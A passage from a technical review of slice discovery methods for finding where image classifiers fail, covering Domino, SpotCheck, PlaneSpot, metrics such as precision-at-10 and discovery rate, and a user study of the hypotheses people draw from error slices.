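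Even a correct proposal might fail the test, because the error slice here would be "no watermark". If a share $p$ of the images has the tag, the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy without the tag is

$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{without}}=p\,(A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}})$$

With $p=0.2$, roughly the share for the horses, an accuracy of 100% with the tag and 50% without it would give a gap of only 10 points. HiBug2 requires a gap of more than 20 points, which is impossible here even if the classifier missed every horse without a tag. Directly comparing images with and without the attribute would give a gap of 50 points.

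Methods that take their candidates from the classifier, such as SpRAy, do not need a list of attributes. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, extract concepts from a network's internal activity, then rank the concepts by whether correcting the network's errors would strengthen or weaken them. Someone still has to work out what each concept represents. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, consider it impractical to anticipate every important slice, so they first cluster a detector's errors, then have language models explain the clusters and let experts enter their own hypotheses.

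### A tagger with the same blind spots

Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags in HiBug2 will hardly change a slice's average accuracy. This is true if the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, but some images may be hard for both models.

Of the 50 waterbirds on land in the earlier example, the classifier got 30 right and 20 wrong, an accuracy of 60%. Suppose the tagger recognises the land in 90% of the images the classifier got right, but in only 30% of those it got wrong, perhaps because the forest is dark. The slice contains 27 correct images and 6 errors, so its accuracy appears to be 82%. Its gap from the class average shrinks from 36 points to 14, which is too small for HiBug2 to report. If the tagger had instead found 33 of the 50 images at random, the slice's expected accuracy would still be 60%.

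HiBug2's results suggest that models often share weaknesses in some tasks. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, and by 31% among three bear classifiers, compared with 10% expected for unrelated rankings. One of the bear classifiers was BLIP, which HiBug uses as its tagger. But the same tags defined the slices for every model, so tagging mistakes could also have affected the overlap.

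Even an accurate tagger misses many images when a slice is defined by several tags. Rezaei and colleagues checked the RAM tagger on 100 photographs of butterflies and found that it detected 82% of the attributes present. If misses are independent, RAM will find every attribute of a three-attribute slice in only 55% of the images that have all three.

A tag can also reveal a mistake in the label. Among PRIME's failure modes for the class "cat", the classifier's accuracy was 28.6% on images tagged "bengal tiger" and "walk", compared with 89.6% for the whole class. Some of these photographs may really show tigers, since "zoo" and "enclosure" were also failing tags. In that case the classifier was right and the label was wrong. RAM and the classifier might instead have both mistaken striped cats for tigers, which could be checked by looking at the images.

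Some attributes don't need a tagger. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model write each proposed pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any sentence, so a tagging model's blind spots cannot affect the tags. A similar program can check an image for a strip of padding or low brightness, but it cannot check whether the image shows a forest.

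## Tests on slices planted in advance

Chen and colleagues note in an appendix to HiBug2 that "error slices have no ground truths": nobody has a complete list of a classifier's error slices on an ordinary dataset to check a method's answers against. Researchers therefore plant slices. They build a dataset or model so that the classifier fails on a subset they have chosen, hide the subset from the method, and count how often the method finds it. Waterbirds is a small test of this kind. Most of the evidence on how well the clustering methods work comes from two much larger ones: the evaluation framework that Eyuboglu and colleagues built for Domino, and SpotCheck, by Plumb and colleagues.

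### Scoring a list of candidate slices

Suppose the true slices are $S_1,\dots,S_M$ and a method returns the candidates $\hat S_1,\dots,\hat S_K$. Precision-at-10 looks only at the ten images that rank highest in each candidate. For each true slice, one takes the candidate that matches it best:

$$P_{10}(S_m)=\max_k\frac{|\text{top ten of }\hat S_k\,\cap\,S_m|}{10}$$

and then averages over the true slices. A method loses nothing for missing the rest of a slice, or for returning useless candidates alongside a good one.

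Plumb and colleagues therefore score whole slices. The precision of a candidate is the share of its images that come from the true slice:

$$P(\hat S_k,S_m)=\frac{|\hat S_k\cap S_m|}{|\hat S_k|}$$

A candidate "belongs to" a true slice if this share is at least $\lambda_p$. The recall of a true slice is the share of its images that appear in the candidates belonging to it, taken together:

$$R(S_m)=\frac{1}{|S_m|}\;\Big|\,S_m\cap\bigcup_{k:\,P(\hat S_k,S_m)\ge\lambda_p}\hat S_k\Big|$$

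Pooling the candidates makes sense because someone who sees both "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras. The discovery rate is the fraction of true slices with a recall of at least $\lambda_r$, and the false discovery rate is the fraction of candidates that belong to no true slice:

$$\text{DR}=\frac1M\sum_m \mathbf 1\big[R(S_m)\ge\lambda_r\big],\qquad \text{FDR}=\frac1K\sum_k \mathbf 1\big[\max_m P(\hat S_k,S_m)<\lambda_p\big]$$

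Imagine two planted slices among some waterbirds, 50 birds on land and 40 birds over water at night, and a method that returns four candidates with no images in common:

| Candidate | Images | On land | At night | Neither | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 27 | 0 | 3 | 0.90 (land) |
| 2 | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0.83 (land) |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 0.80 (night) |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0.40 (night) |

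With both thresholds at 0.8, candidates 1 and 2 belong to the land slice and contain 42 of its 50 images, a recall of 0.84, so the method has discovered it. Candidate 3 belongs to the night slice but contains only half of its images, which is below the recall threshold. The discovery rate is 1/2, and the false discovery rate is 1/4 because of candidate 4. If we lower both thresholds to 0.5, the same output has a discovery rate of 1, while precision-at-10 could be 1.0 at either setting.

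Most papers still report only precision-at-k because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, candidates and true slices can split and merge, so any recall figure depends on the rule for matching them. But precision alone can hide a misleading result. Plumb and colleagues point to examples in the Domino paper where Domino returned men with glasses for a planted slice of people with glasses, women with brown hair for people with brown hair, and smiling women for smiling people. Every returned image belongs to the planted slice, but a reader might conclude that the model has a problem with gender.

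A precise candidate can also give the wrong error rate. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, write the error rate $e$ of a returned set $C$ as a mixture:

$$e(C)=p\;e(C\cap S)+(1-p)\;e(C\setminus S)$$

where $p$ is the precision of $C$ for the slice $S$ that it supposedly represents. Suppose the model misclassifies 20 of the 50 birds on land. A method that favours errors might return those 20, another 20 land birds that the model got right, and 10 misclassified birds on water. The precision is 0.8, but the error rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60%, when the true figure for land birds is 40%. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that people who use slice discovery typically assume the two rates are comparable.

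### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues started from heavily labelled data: CelebA, ImageNet with its hierarchy of classes, 377,110 chest X-rays labelled for fourteen conditions, and EEG recordings (electrical signals from the brain) labelled for seizures. To plant a correlation slice, they chose a class and an attribute, then dropped images until the two had the correlation they wanted. They trained a new network on each dataset and kept the pair as a test setting if accuracy on the slice was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. This gave 984 settings with photographs, 221 with X-rays and 30 with EEG.

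A trained network may also fail on coherent subsets that nobody planted, and a method that found one of those would get no credit. The team therefore built a further 1,603 settings with simulated models. In the photograph settings, a random generator gives the right answer 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it, so the errors outside the slice have no pattern.

Domino found 36% of the slices in the 1,235 settings with trained networks, and no earlier method found more than 23%. On photographs, Domino correctly named 35% to 41% of slices, and the share was highest for correlation slices.

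Correlation slices, the type that involves spurious attributes, account for 706 of the 1,235 settings. Clustering added little on these slices, where Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that groups images using only their true and predicted labels, so that all waterbirds classified as landbirds form one group. On rare and noisy label slices in photographs, Domino's model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method, when both used CLIP embeddings.

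The table of 1,000 waterbirds earlier in this reference shows how that can happen. Of the 39 misclassified waterbirds, 20 are on land, so ten images drawn at random from this group would have an expected precision of 0.51, even though the slice makes up only 5% of the class. This precision rises as the background causes a larger share of the errors. Domino starts with the same groups but divides them further by content, which probably scattered the exceptions over several clusters. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting these groups may be enough when the correlation is strong.

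When someone suspects a spurious attribute in a two-class problem, it is practical to look through each kind of error before running anything more complicated. This works less well with many classes and contexts. On NICO++, each class has five kinds of exception, so a group of errors could mix all five.

The choice of embedding also mattered less for correlation slices. In photographs, CLIP embeddings gave a precision-at-10 nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own embeddings when averaged over all slice types, but the gap was much smaller on correlation slices. On X-rays, the classifier's embeddings were competitive for correlation slices but the worst choice for the other two types. Eyuboglu and colleagues think this is because a model that relies on an attribute will probably represent it. BiT, a network trained only on images, did as well as CLIP on the trained models, so the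 advantage over the classifier's embeddings does not come from CLIP's knowledge of language.

These scores also need to be compared with chance. If the label and the attribute each apply to half of the images, a correlation of $\alpha$ leaves $(1-\alpha)/2$ of each class as exceptions to the correlation. That is 10% at the framework's strongest correlation (0.8) and 40% at its weakest (0.2). At 0.2, ten random images from the right class would therefore have an expected precision of 0.4.

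### SpotCheck: squares, circles and text

Plumb and colleagues wanted to know every slice on which a model fails so that they could also count false discoveries. They generated simple pictures containing squares, rectangles, circles or text on a plain or speckled background. Between six and eight features vary in each dataset, such as whether there is a circle or whether the square has stripes. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict whether a picture contains a square, and planted one to three slices per model by mislabeling every training picture in those slices. Each slice is narrowly defined by five to seven features. One example is pictures of striped orange squares with text on a speckled background.

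The networks were 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them. The program draws each feature independently at random, so pictures inside and outside a slice differ systematically only in the features that define it. Those features must therefore change the prediction, so an error slice shows that these networks rely on them, as a randomised experiment would. Error slices in photographs can rarely show this.

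The team tested PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino and a fourth method, Barlow, which sorts images with a decision tree. They ran each method on 100 combinations of dataset, slices and model, allowing it to return ten candidates, with both thresholds at 0.8. They then repeated the experiment on photographs from MS-COCO, where the network had to recognise, for example, whether a picture contained an animal. The planted slices were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", again given wrong labels in training. A smaller experiment used photographs from OpenImages, with kinds of birds as slices.

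| Method | SpotCheck, discovery rate | SpotCheck, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The drop in discovery rates from shapes to photographs is larger than the reported rates show, because Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 0.5 for COCO. For OpenImages, they lowered the recall threshold further, to 0.3. Even with the looser thresholds, the best method missed more than half of the slices in COCO. They warn against using discovery rates on shapes to estimate rates on realistic images.

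The false discovery rates are also lower than a user should expect. Plumb and colleagues counted only the candidates needed to reach each method's discovery rate, and left out the models for which a method found nothing. Counting only those candidates avoids penalising a method for being told to return ten when there was one slice. But someone auditing a real model doesn't know when the last true slice has appeared, and will go on to read the worse candidates.

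Spotlight did better than Domino on shapes and much worse on COCO. The choice of embedding explains at least part of this. When the team gave Domino the classifier's embeddings instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate on shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80, level with Spotlight. They suspect that CLIP is better suited to COCO because photographs resemble its training data more than coloured squares do. X-rays and microscope images, like the squares, may resemble that data less than photographs do.

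### Several slices, narrow slices and settings nobody can tune

When a model had more slices, all four methods found a smaller share of them, and a larger share of the methods' candidates were false. Plumb and colleagues examined the images in the slices that each method missed. Candidates that combined two or more true slices contained 33% of these images for Spotlight, 36% for Domino, 39% for Barlow and 57% for PlaneSpot. In eight of the ten cases where PlaneSpot merged slices most heavily, a person could see them as separate groups on its two-dimensional map, so the embedding was usually not the cause.

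Merging slices matters for spurious attributes because a model can rely on several. If a candidate mixes birds in forests with birds beside boats, a reader may see no common attribute and discard it, or notice only the forests. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which methods that fixed a single slice often lowered performance on others, so repairing only the forest fault can make the model worse.

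Narrow slices were harder for every method except Spotlight. Each additional yes-or-no feature roughly halves the number of pictures in a slice, so a slice defined by seven features is about a quarter the size of one defined by five. On COCO, all the methods did worse on slices defined by two objects, such as elephants with people, than on slices defined by one. To establish this, the team ran separate experiments with a single slice per model, because networks with several planted slices were less likely to learn the narrow ones.

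All the methods were also less likely to find a slice that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own embedding, were less sensitive to the choice of features than Domino and Barlow, which use an outside model. This fits Domino's results on correlation slices and is a reason to try the classifier's embedding when CLIP may not represent the suspected attribute well.

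Results also depended heavily on each method's main setting. These are discovery rates on 20 additional models that the team used for tuning:

| Method | Setting | Too low | Best | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Weight on labels and predictions, γ | 0.48 (γ = 5) | 0.72 (γ = 10) | 0.60 (γ = 20) |
| Spotlight | Minimum size of region | 0.49 (0.5%) | 0.88 (1% or 2%) | 0.48 (4%) |
| PlaneSpot | Weight on confidence, w | 0.57 (w = 0) | 0.95 (w = 0.025) | 0.87 (w = 0.1) |

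Computing a discovery rate requires knowing the slices in advance, so the user of a real dataset can't produce a table like this. The best setting may also differ between slices in the same model. Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 whether the minimum size was 1% or 2%, but the two settings performed quite differently depending on how narrow the slice was. Running a method several times with different settings is a sensible precaution, though it produces more candidates to check.

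### Later reruns with different winners

Yu and colleagues reran three of the methods on the 886 settings that Domino's developers released, and also tested their own algorithm, which maximises compactness. The table gives precision-at-10.

| Method | Correlation slices (520) | Rare slices (118) | Noisy label slices (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
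| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot, the best method on SpotCheck, came last on every type. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings for all the methods, whereas PlaneSpot normally compresses the classifier's own embeddings. The settings also differ. SpotCheck's networks are almost always wrong inside a planted slice, and PlaneSpot clusters partly on the classifier's confidence, so a gap of only 10 points would give it a much weaker signal.

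All four methods did worse on correlation slices than on noisy label slices. The best score, 47.4%, means that on average fewer than five of the top ten images came from the planted slice. Yu and colleagues used the same compactness weight for the whole benchmark, so their lead did not come from tuning it to individual settings.

Wang and colleagues also ran Domino on photographs from this framework and reported a precision-at-10 of 0.45 for correlation slices, 0.40 for rare ones and 0.60 for noisy labels. Correlation slices were easier than rare ones in their run but harder in Yu and colleagues' run. The two teams used different settings, and Yu and colleagues scored only the slice on which each model did worst. Claims that a method is better at one type of slice than another therefore warrant some caution.

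Wang and colleagues ran their own method, InfEmbed, on a version of SpotCheck with fewer features. InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 versus 0.85) but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 versus 0.07). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much work it takes to check a false candidate.

In 2026, Konforti and colleagues applied Spotlight to an ordinary Waterbirds classifier, and its precision-at-10 was 0.05. Spotlight's developers had warned of this problem, but its discovery rate of 0.79 on shapes did not reveal it.

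### How planted slices differ from natural ones

Wrong labels are an unusual cause of failure, but Plumb and colleagues used them because nothing else reliably worked. On 50 further SpotCheck models, they flipped each label in the planted slices with a probability of 50%, and 36 of the models learned all the slices. With a probability of 30%, only five did. When they instead removed the pictures in a slice from the training set, none of the 50 models ended up with the intended slices, because the networks handled the unseen combinations of shape and colour well.

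SpotCheck and its COCO version therefore test something close to Domino's noisy label type, in an extreme form. A network that learns to answer "no" whenever there is a circle follows a definite rule and gets nearly the whole slice wrong. If a network instead learns to use water as a sign of waterbirds, it may still get 60% of the waterbirds on land right, and its mistakes will be spread over the blurrier or smaller birds. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether their planted slices resemble natural ones. The correlation settings in Domino's framework are the more relevant test for spurious attributes, and the scores there are lower.

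Planting a slice does not always make a model do worse on it. On COCO, Plumb and colleagues kept a model only if its recall on every planted slice was at least 20 points lower than elsewhere, which ruled out 25 of 90 models. Yu and colleagues found that in Domino's public settings, models did better than average on several of the slices that were supposed to be errors. A method that correctly ignored those slices would lose points if the evaluation counted them.

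Even a clear performance gap can mislead the experimenters. Suppose the planted slice is "zebras" and a network's recall is 25 points lower on it, but all of the extra errors are on zebras in zoos. A method that returned "zebras in zoos" would identify the failure more accurately than the planted slice does. But if a third of the zebra photographs were taken in zoos, the method's recall for the planted slice would be about 0.33, and it would count as a miss despite its perfect precision.

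Some discoveries that a strict count would score as false are real faults that nobody planted. Konforti and colleagues made a dataset from pairs of handwritten digits between 0 and 3, with their sum as the label. They planted two slices: pairs of ones without the red colour that most such pairs had, and pairs of twos, which they made rare. Their method, CB-SLICE, found both, but it also returned an unplanted slice in which the network treated a 3 on the right as a 2 and predicted a sum of 5 instead of 6. This is a real and fairly specific fault. Konforti and colleagues judged such extra slices only by looking at examples, since they had no correct answer to score them against. Plumb and colleagues report no false discovery rate for COCO for the same reason, as the networks there may well have had faults that nobody planted.

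Experimenters can also plant only slices they have labels for. Yu and colleagues object that such evaluation depends on the quality of the metadata and may miss failures the metadata do not describe. The slices in Domino's photograph settings come from CelebA's attributes and ImageNet's subclasses, all of which have ordinary names. This probably favours methods that use CLIP or captions. None of these settings contains anything like the source tag on the horse photographs or the padding around the aeroplanes, so a high score is little evidence that a method would find one.

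### Waterbirds as a test with a known answer

It is hard to tune a method to each answer across 1,235 settings. It is easier on Waterbirds, which has one answer that every developer knows. A developer who changes the number of clusters, the list of candidate words or the prompt until "forest" appears has used that knowledge, even if unintentionally. The most explicit case is Zhang and colleagues' prompt, which mentioned that the birds had been moved onto different backgrounds.

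The official Waterbirds validation set also makes the planted slice easier to find, because it has 133 waterbirds on each background. If a model correctly classifies 60% of the waterbirds on land and 98% of those on water, it misclassifies about 53 on land and 3 on water. Ten misclassified waterbirds picked at random would then have an expected precision of 0.95 for the slice of waterbirds on land. FACTS and Domino reached a precision-at-10 of 1.0 on Waterbirds, which is only slightly better.

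Konforti and colleagues instead used a skewed validation set, so that information about the known slices wouldn't influence the choice of model. On that set, Domino scored only 0.53 on an ordinary classifier. A skewed set is closer to what a developer would have in practice, but it contains few exceptions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a kind of error that is missing from the validation images.

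## What people conclude from a slice, and how often they are right

Scores on planted slices count images, but an auditor has to turn the images into a statement about the classifier, such as "the model misses zebras when there are people in the picture". That statement covers every picture of zebras with people, while the slice contains only those that an algorithm selected, partly because the model got them wrong.

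### Twenty missed zebras

Plumb and colleagues' hypothetical model, which recognises 90% of zebras with people, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of zebras and the model recognises 880 of them. People appear in 200 of the photographs, and it recognises the zebra in 180 of those. An algorithm that favours errors returns the other 20. Every picture in this slice shows a zebra with people, so the slice is perfectly coherent, and the model's accuracy on it is 0%. Compared with the class, that looks like a gap of 88 points. The true performance gap uses all 200 pictures:

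$$\frac{880}{1000}-\frac{180}{200}=0.88-0.90=-0.02$$

The model is two points better on zebras with people than on zebras in general. A developer who relied on the slice might collect more photographs of zebras with people, although 100 of the 120 errors are on zebras without people.

The effect does not require an algorithm to discard every correct prediction. If it is $w$ times as likely to include a misclassified image as a correctly classified one, a group with true accuracy $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of about

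$$\frac{a}{a+w(1-a)}$$

With $a=0.9$ and $w=9$, this is 50%. Konforti and colleagues' method is the extreme case because it clusters only errors, so accuracy within each slice is always zero.

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem with real errors, though in text. It studied BiDAF, a network that answers a question by marking a phrase in a passage. Several experts suspected that other phrases of the right type, or distractors, easily led it to a wrong answer. For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who, it named the composer of the 1996 version. But BiDAF was almost as accurate when the passage contained distractors. It got 79% of those answers exactly right, compared with 80% for all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item. The errors alone seem to confirm the suspicion, because a search found 192 of this kind, 5.7% of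 the total. The experts who had suspected distractors dropped or revised the idea after they looked at the correct answers too.

### Fifteen readers and sixty slices

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw the wrong conclusion. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in MS-COCO photographs, without planting any failures, and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each class they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, and made four more "slices" by drawing misclassified images at random, for a total of 60 across the five classes.

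The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source a slice came from. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images, with the errors outlined in red, and the model's accuracy on those images. They wrote one description of the group, marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the description was to write. Three people described each slice, for a total of 180 hypotheses.

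To check a hypothesis, the researchers ranked the test images of that class by their CLIP similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched it, without knowing which method had produced the slice or whether the model had classified the images correctly. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical images of the class. They did not score 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching images.

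Of the 136 conclusions that remained, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007), and it stayed significant at every threshold from 10 to 40 points. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could be due to chance (p = 0.38). The team included PlaneSpot's developers, so it had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

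The 35% shows that people can learn something from an unsorted pile of errors. A group on which the model does badly will be over-represented in the pile, like the waterbirds on land that made up half of the errors in the earlier example. Domino's slices raised the figure by 38 points, to 73%, so readers were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Coherent slices and disagreeing readers

The slices from Domino and PlaneSpot were clearly more coherent than the random errors. Participants found them easier to describe and marked about 13 of the 20 images as fitting their description, compared with 9 for random errors. But more coherent slices did not yield noticeably more reliable hypotheses. The rank correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the performance gap was only 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared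 with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods.

This happened with the zebras, where all 20 images match but the hypothesis is false. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms' preference for errors is responsible. But with fewer than 90 hypotheses, the data are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3, so coherence may be weakly informative. It is still a poor substitute for checking, which matters because newer work continues to aim for coherence. Yu and colleagues, for instance, define the task as finding high-error slices that are "as coherent as possible".

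Readers also disagreed about what they saw. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including a PlaneSpot slice that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. The researchers counted agreement fairly generously, treating two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did. Of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent, both annotators had marked only 26.

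Some of the disagreement may come from the task. The instructions told participants to find one concept that matched as many of the images as possible, even if the slice seemed to contain several. In a pilot study without that rule, people often wrote things like "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". With the rule, two people could each pick a different half of such a description and both be right. The rule also directs attention to what the 20 images share, whereas a developer might do better to ask how the misclassified images differ from those the model got right.

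### How the check images affect the score

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found the images for the check. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, and these are often easy for the classifier. The classifier recognised 58% of all the broccoli in the test set but 88% of the 100 images most similar to "a photo of broccoli". For skis, it recognised 74% in the whole test set but only 62% in the 100 most similar images.

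The researchers compared one CLIP sample with another so that this bias would partly cancel. They also tried comparing the matching images with the whole class, both with the same search and with one that looks for images that fit the description better than they fit the class name. The table gives the share of hypotheses that were correct.

| Search | Compared with | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors | All |
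|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to description | Typical images of the class | 73% | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| Similarity to description | Whole class | 53% | 41% | 20% | 37% |
| Description rather than class name | Whole class | 89% | 67% | 48% | 68% |

In all three versions, the three sources rank in the same order and coherence fails to predict correctness. But the overall share of correct hypotheses ranges from 37% to 68%, so it would be much too precise to say that 73% of Domino's slices lead to correct conclusions. For example, if the model is right on 65% of the images that match a broccoli hypothesis, the hypothesis is correct in the first row, because 65% is 23 points below 88%, but false in the second, because the model does better on these images than on broccoli as a whole.

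Two features of the design may favour Domino. Domino clusters CLIP embeddings, and the researchers used CLIP to find the check images, so a description of a Domino slice could easily retrieve images from the same part of CLIP space. The check images also came from the test set that the algorithms had already searched, so a slice's own errors could reappear in the check. If 10 of 40 check images were errors from the slice and the model got 80% of the other 30 right, its accuracy on the check images would be 60%. A group with no real gap would then be on the borderline of counting as a failure. Using check images from a part of the test set that no algorithm had seen would have avoided this overlap.

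The significance tests assume the hypotheses are independent, but 15 people wrote them all and three people described each slice, so the p-values are probably too small. The study also covers only one network and five classes of everyday objects. Radiologists reading X-rays might do better than these students because they know what normally varies between images, or worse because they have firm expectations. Leaving out hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching images is a particular limitation for studying spurious attributes. When an attribute nearly always appears with its class, exceptions are rare, so the researchers could not score hypotheses about them.

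### Checking a description while writing it

Several participants said they wanted to see more than the 20 images in the slice. One wanted to retrieve others from the dataset "to see how good my label (hypothesis) was". Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers at a technology company for *VibE* and found that engineers seldom make such checks in practice. Most went straight from a suspected cause to changing the model or requesting more data. One engineer had looked at pictures of burgers that the model detected badly and found side dishes in all of them, but could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the problem.

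AdaVision, a tool from Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, builds the check into the search. A user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from the billions in LAION-5B. The model under test classifies them, and the user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic. The next search starts from a point $q$ between the embedding of the description, $d$, and a blend $b$ of the embeddings of up to three images already found, preferably failures:

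$$q=\frac{\sin(t\theta)\,d+\sin((1-t)\theta)\,b}{\sin\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and $b$, and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A $t$ near 1 keeps the search close to the text description, and a $t$ near 0 moves it towards pictures like the known failures. The user can then narrow the description, for example to "stop sign in snow". GPT-3, a language model, suggests further descriptions to try.

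In a study with 40 participants, they found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a version that searched only by description. This does not show that their descriptions were right, because steering people towards failures is itself a selection effect. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on six ImageNet classes. They took five descriptions per class from AdaVision sessions and five from Domino, searched the web collection using only the words, and labelled the first 50 matching pictures, leaving out any that the AdaVision users had already seen. The table gives the failure rates of two networks, the larger of which is ViT-H/14.

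| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, phrases from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, phrases from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision users | 28.5% | 56.9% |

One Domino description, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", was clear, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it. The table leaves out the 62% of Domino's template phrases and 33% of its captions that were nonsensical or did not mention the right object.

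The comparison puts Domino at a disadvantage because machines wrote all of its descriptions. A person looking at the same clusters might have written better ones, as Clarify's users did with misclassified images. For ViT-H/14, Domino's failure rates are about six times the rate for the class name alone, although Gao and colleagues describe Domino's rates as close to the baseline. AdaVision's advantage is still large. Its users had searched only for failures of ViT-H/14, yet the ResNet-50 failed on the same descriptions even more often, so many of the descriptions probably cover pictures that are hard for most networks. Others look more like spurious correlations, such as users' finding that ViT-H/14 tended to predict a microwave wherever there was a kitchen countertop.

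Johnson and colleagues point out that tools like AdaVision mostly retrieve images similar to those that already support the user's idea. They propose retrieving counter-evidence instead. *VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) does something similar for studying what CLIP associates with a phrase such as "CEO". While a user collects a group of pictures, the tool can show similar-looking groups with the opposite association. For example, a user who had collected pictures of people with glasses whom CLIP rated as CEO-like, all of them men, would then see women with glasses whom CLIP did not rate that way.

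In a study with 22 participants, half used the full tool and half used a plain sorted list. Many of the list users labelled a group "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. A participant with the full tool started with a similar group, looked at the counterexamples, renamed it "men in suits" and searched for women's formal clothes separately. Groups made with the full tool were also more coherent, yet the two sets of participants were about equally confident (5.7 and 5.5 out of 7). The full tool differed from the list in several ways, so the counterexamples may not explain all of the difference in results. The researchers did not test the descriptions on new images.

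The selection effect can remain even when someone searches the whole dataset for a concept. An expert using VISLIX, a tool built by Yan and colleagues, searched for cars in snow and adjusted a slider to form a slice with 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. The detector's precision on this slice was 0.38 and its recall was 0.27, which implies that it found only three cars correctly. If the expert watched the errors while adjusting the slider, those low figures partly reflect the setting the expert chose.

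It is safer to choose the description first and then score every image that fits it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does this for text. A language model checks each example in the dataset against the user's criterion, so the resulting group does not depend on which examples a search ranks highest. HiBug2's tags do much the same for images, as long as the tagger and the classifier do not fail on the same pictures.

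### A correct hypothesis can still leave the cause open

Even a perfect check of this kind doesn't show why the model fails, as with the small birds on land. A model might miss broccoli on pizza because it relies on other vegetables nearby, or because cheese covers half of each piece. Johnson and colleagues' test would count the hypothesis as correct either way.

Conversely, the distractors in BiDAF's passages hardly lowered its accuracy, but they may still have caused many of the 192 errors. Wu and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in each passage with a meaningless symbol. When they ran the network again, it switched to the right answer in 48% of cases and to a different wrong answer in 29%, usually another distractor of the same type. In the remaining 23% it chose the same place in the text, including the symbol, so something other than the distractor must have caused that choice. The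 48% may overstate the distractors' role, because replacing a network's first choice will sometimes promote a correct second choice, whatever caused the error. Replacing wrong answers of other types as well would have shown how often that happens.

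## Changing the image to test whether the model relies on an attribute

To find out whether a bird classifier uses the background, one can do to a photograph what Wu and colleagues did to text: keep the bird, replace what is behind it, and see whether the prediction changes. Let $x_i^{a}$ be an image with the suspected attribute and $x_i^{a'}$ the same image with something else in its place. If $m$ is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average effect over $n$ images is

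$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m(x_i^{a'})-m(x_i^{a})\big]$$

In the earlier table of 1,000 waterbirds, the model was right on 30 of the 50 birds on land and on 98% of those on water. That could be the model that fails only on small birds, or one that is right on 98% of birds over water and 60% of birds over land, whatever their size. Pasting the 50 land birds onto water separates them:

| Model | Right on land | Right after the move to water | Average effect |
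|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on small birds | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0 |
| Uses the background | 30 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0.38 |

A third model might use the background only when the bird is too small to recognise. Moving the birds would then correct the model's predictions for the 20 small ones, giving an effect of 0.40. Only splitting the result by size would show that the large birds contributed nothing to that effect.

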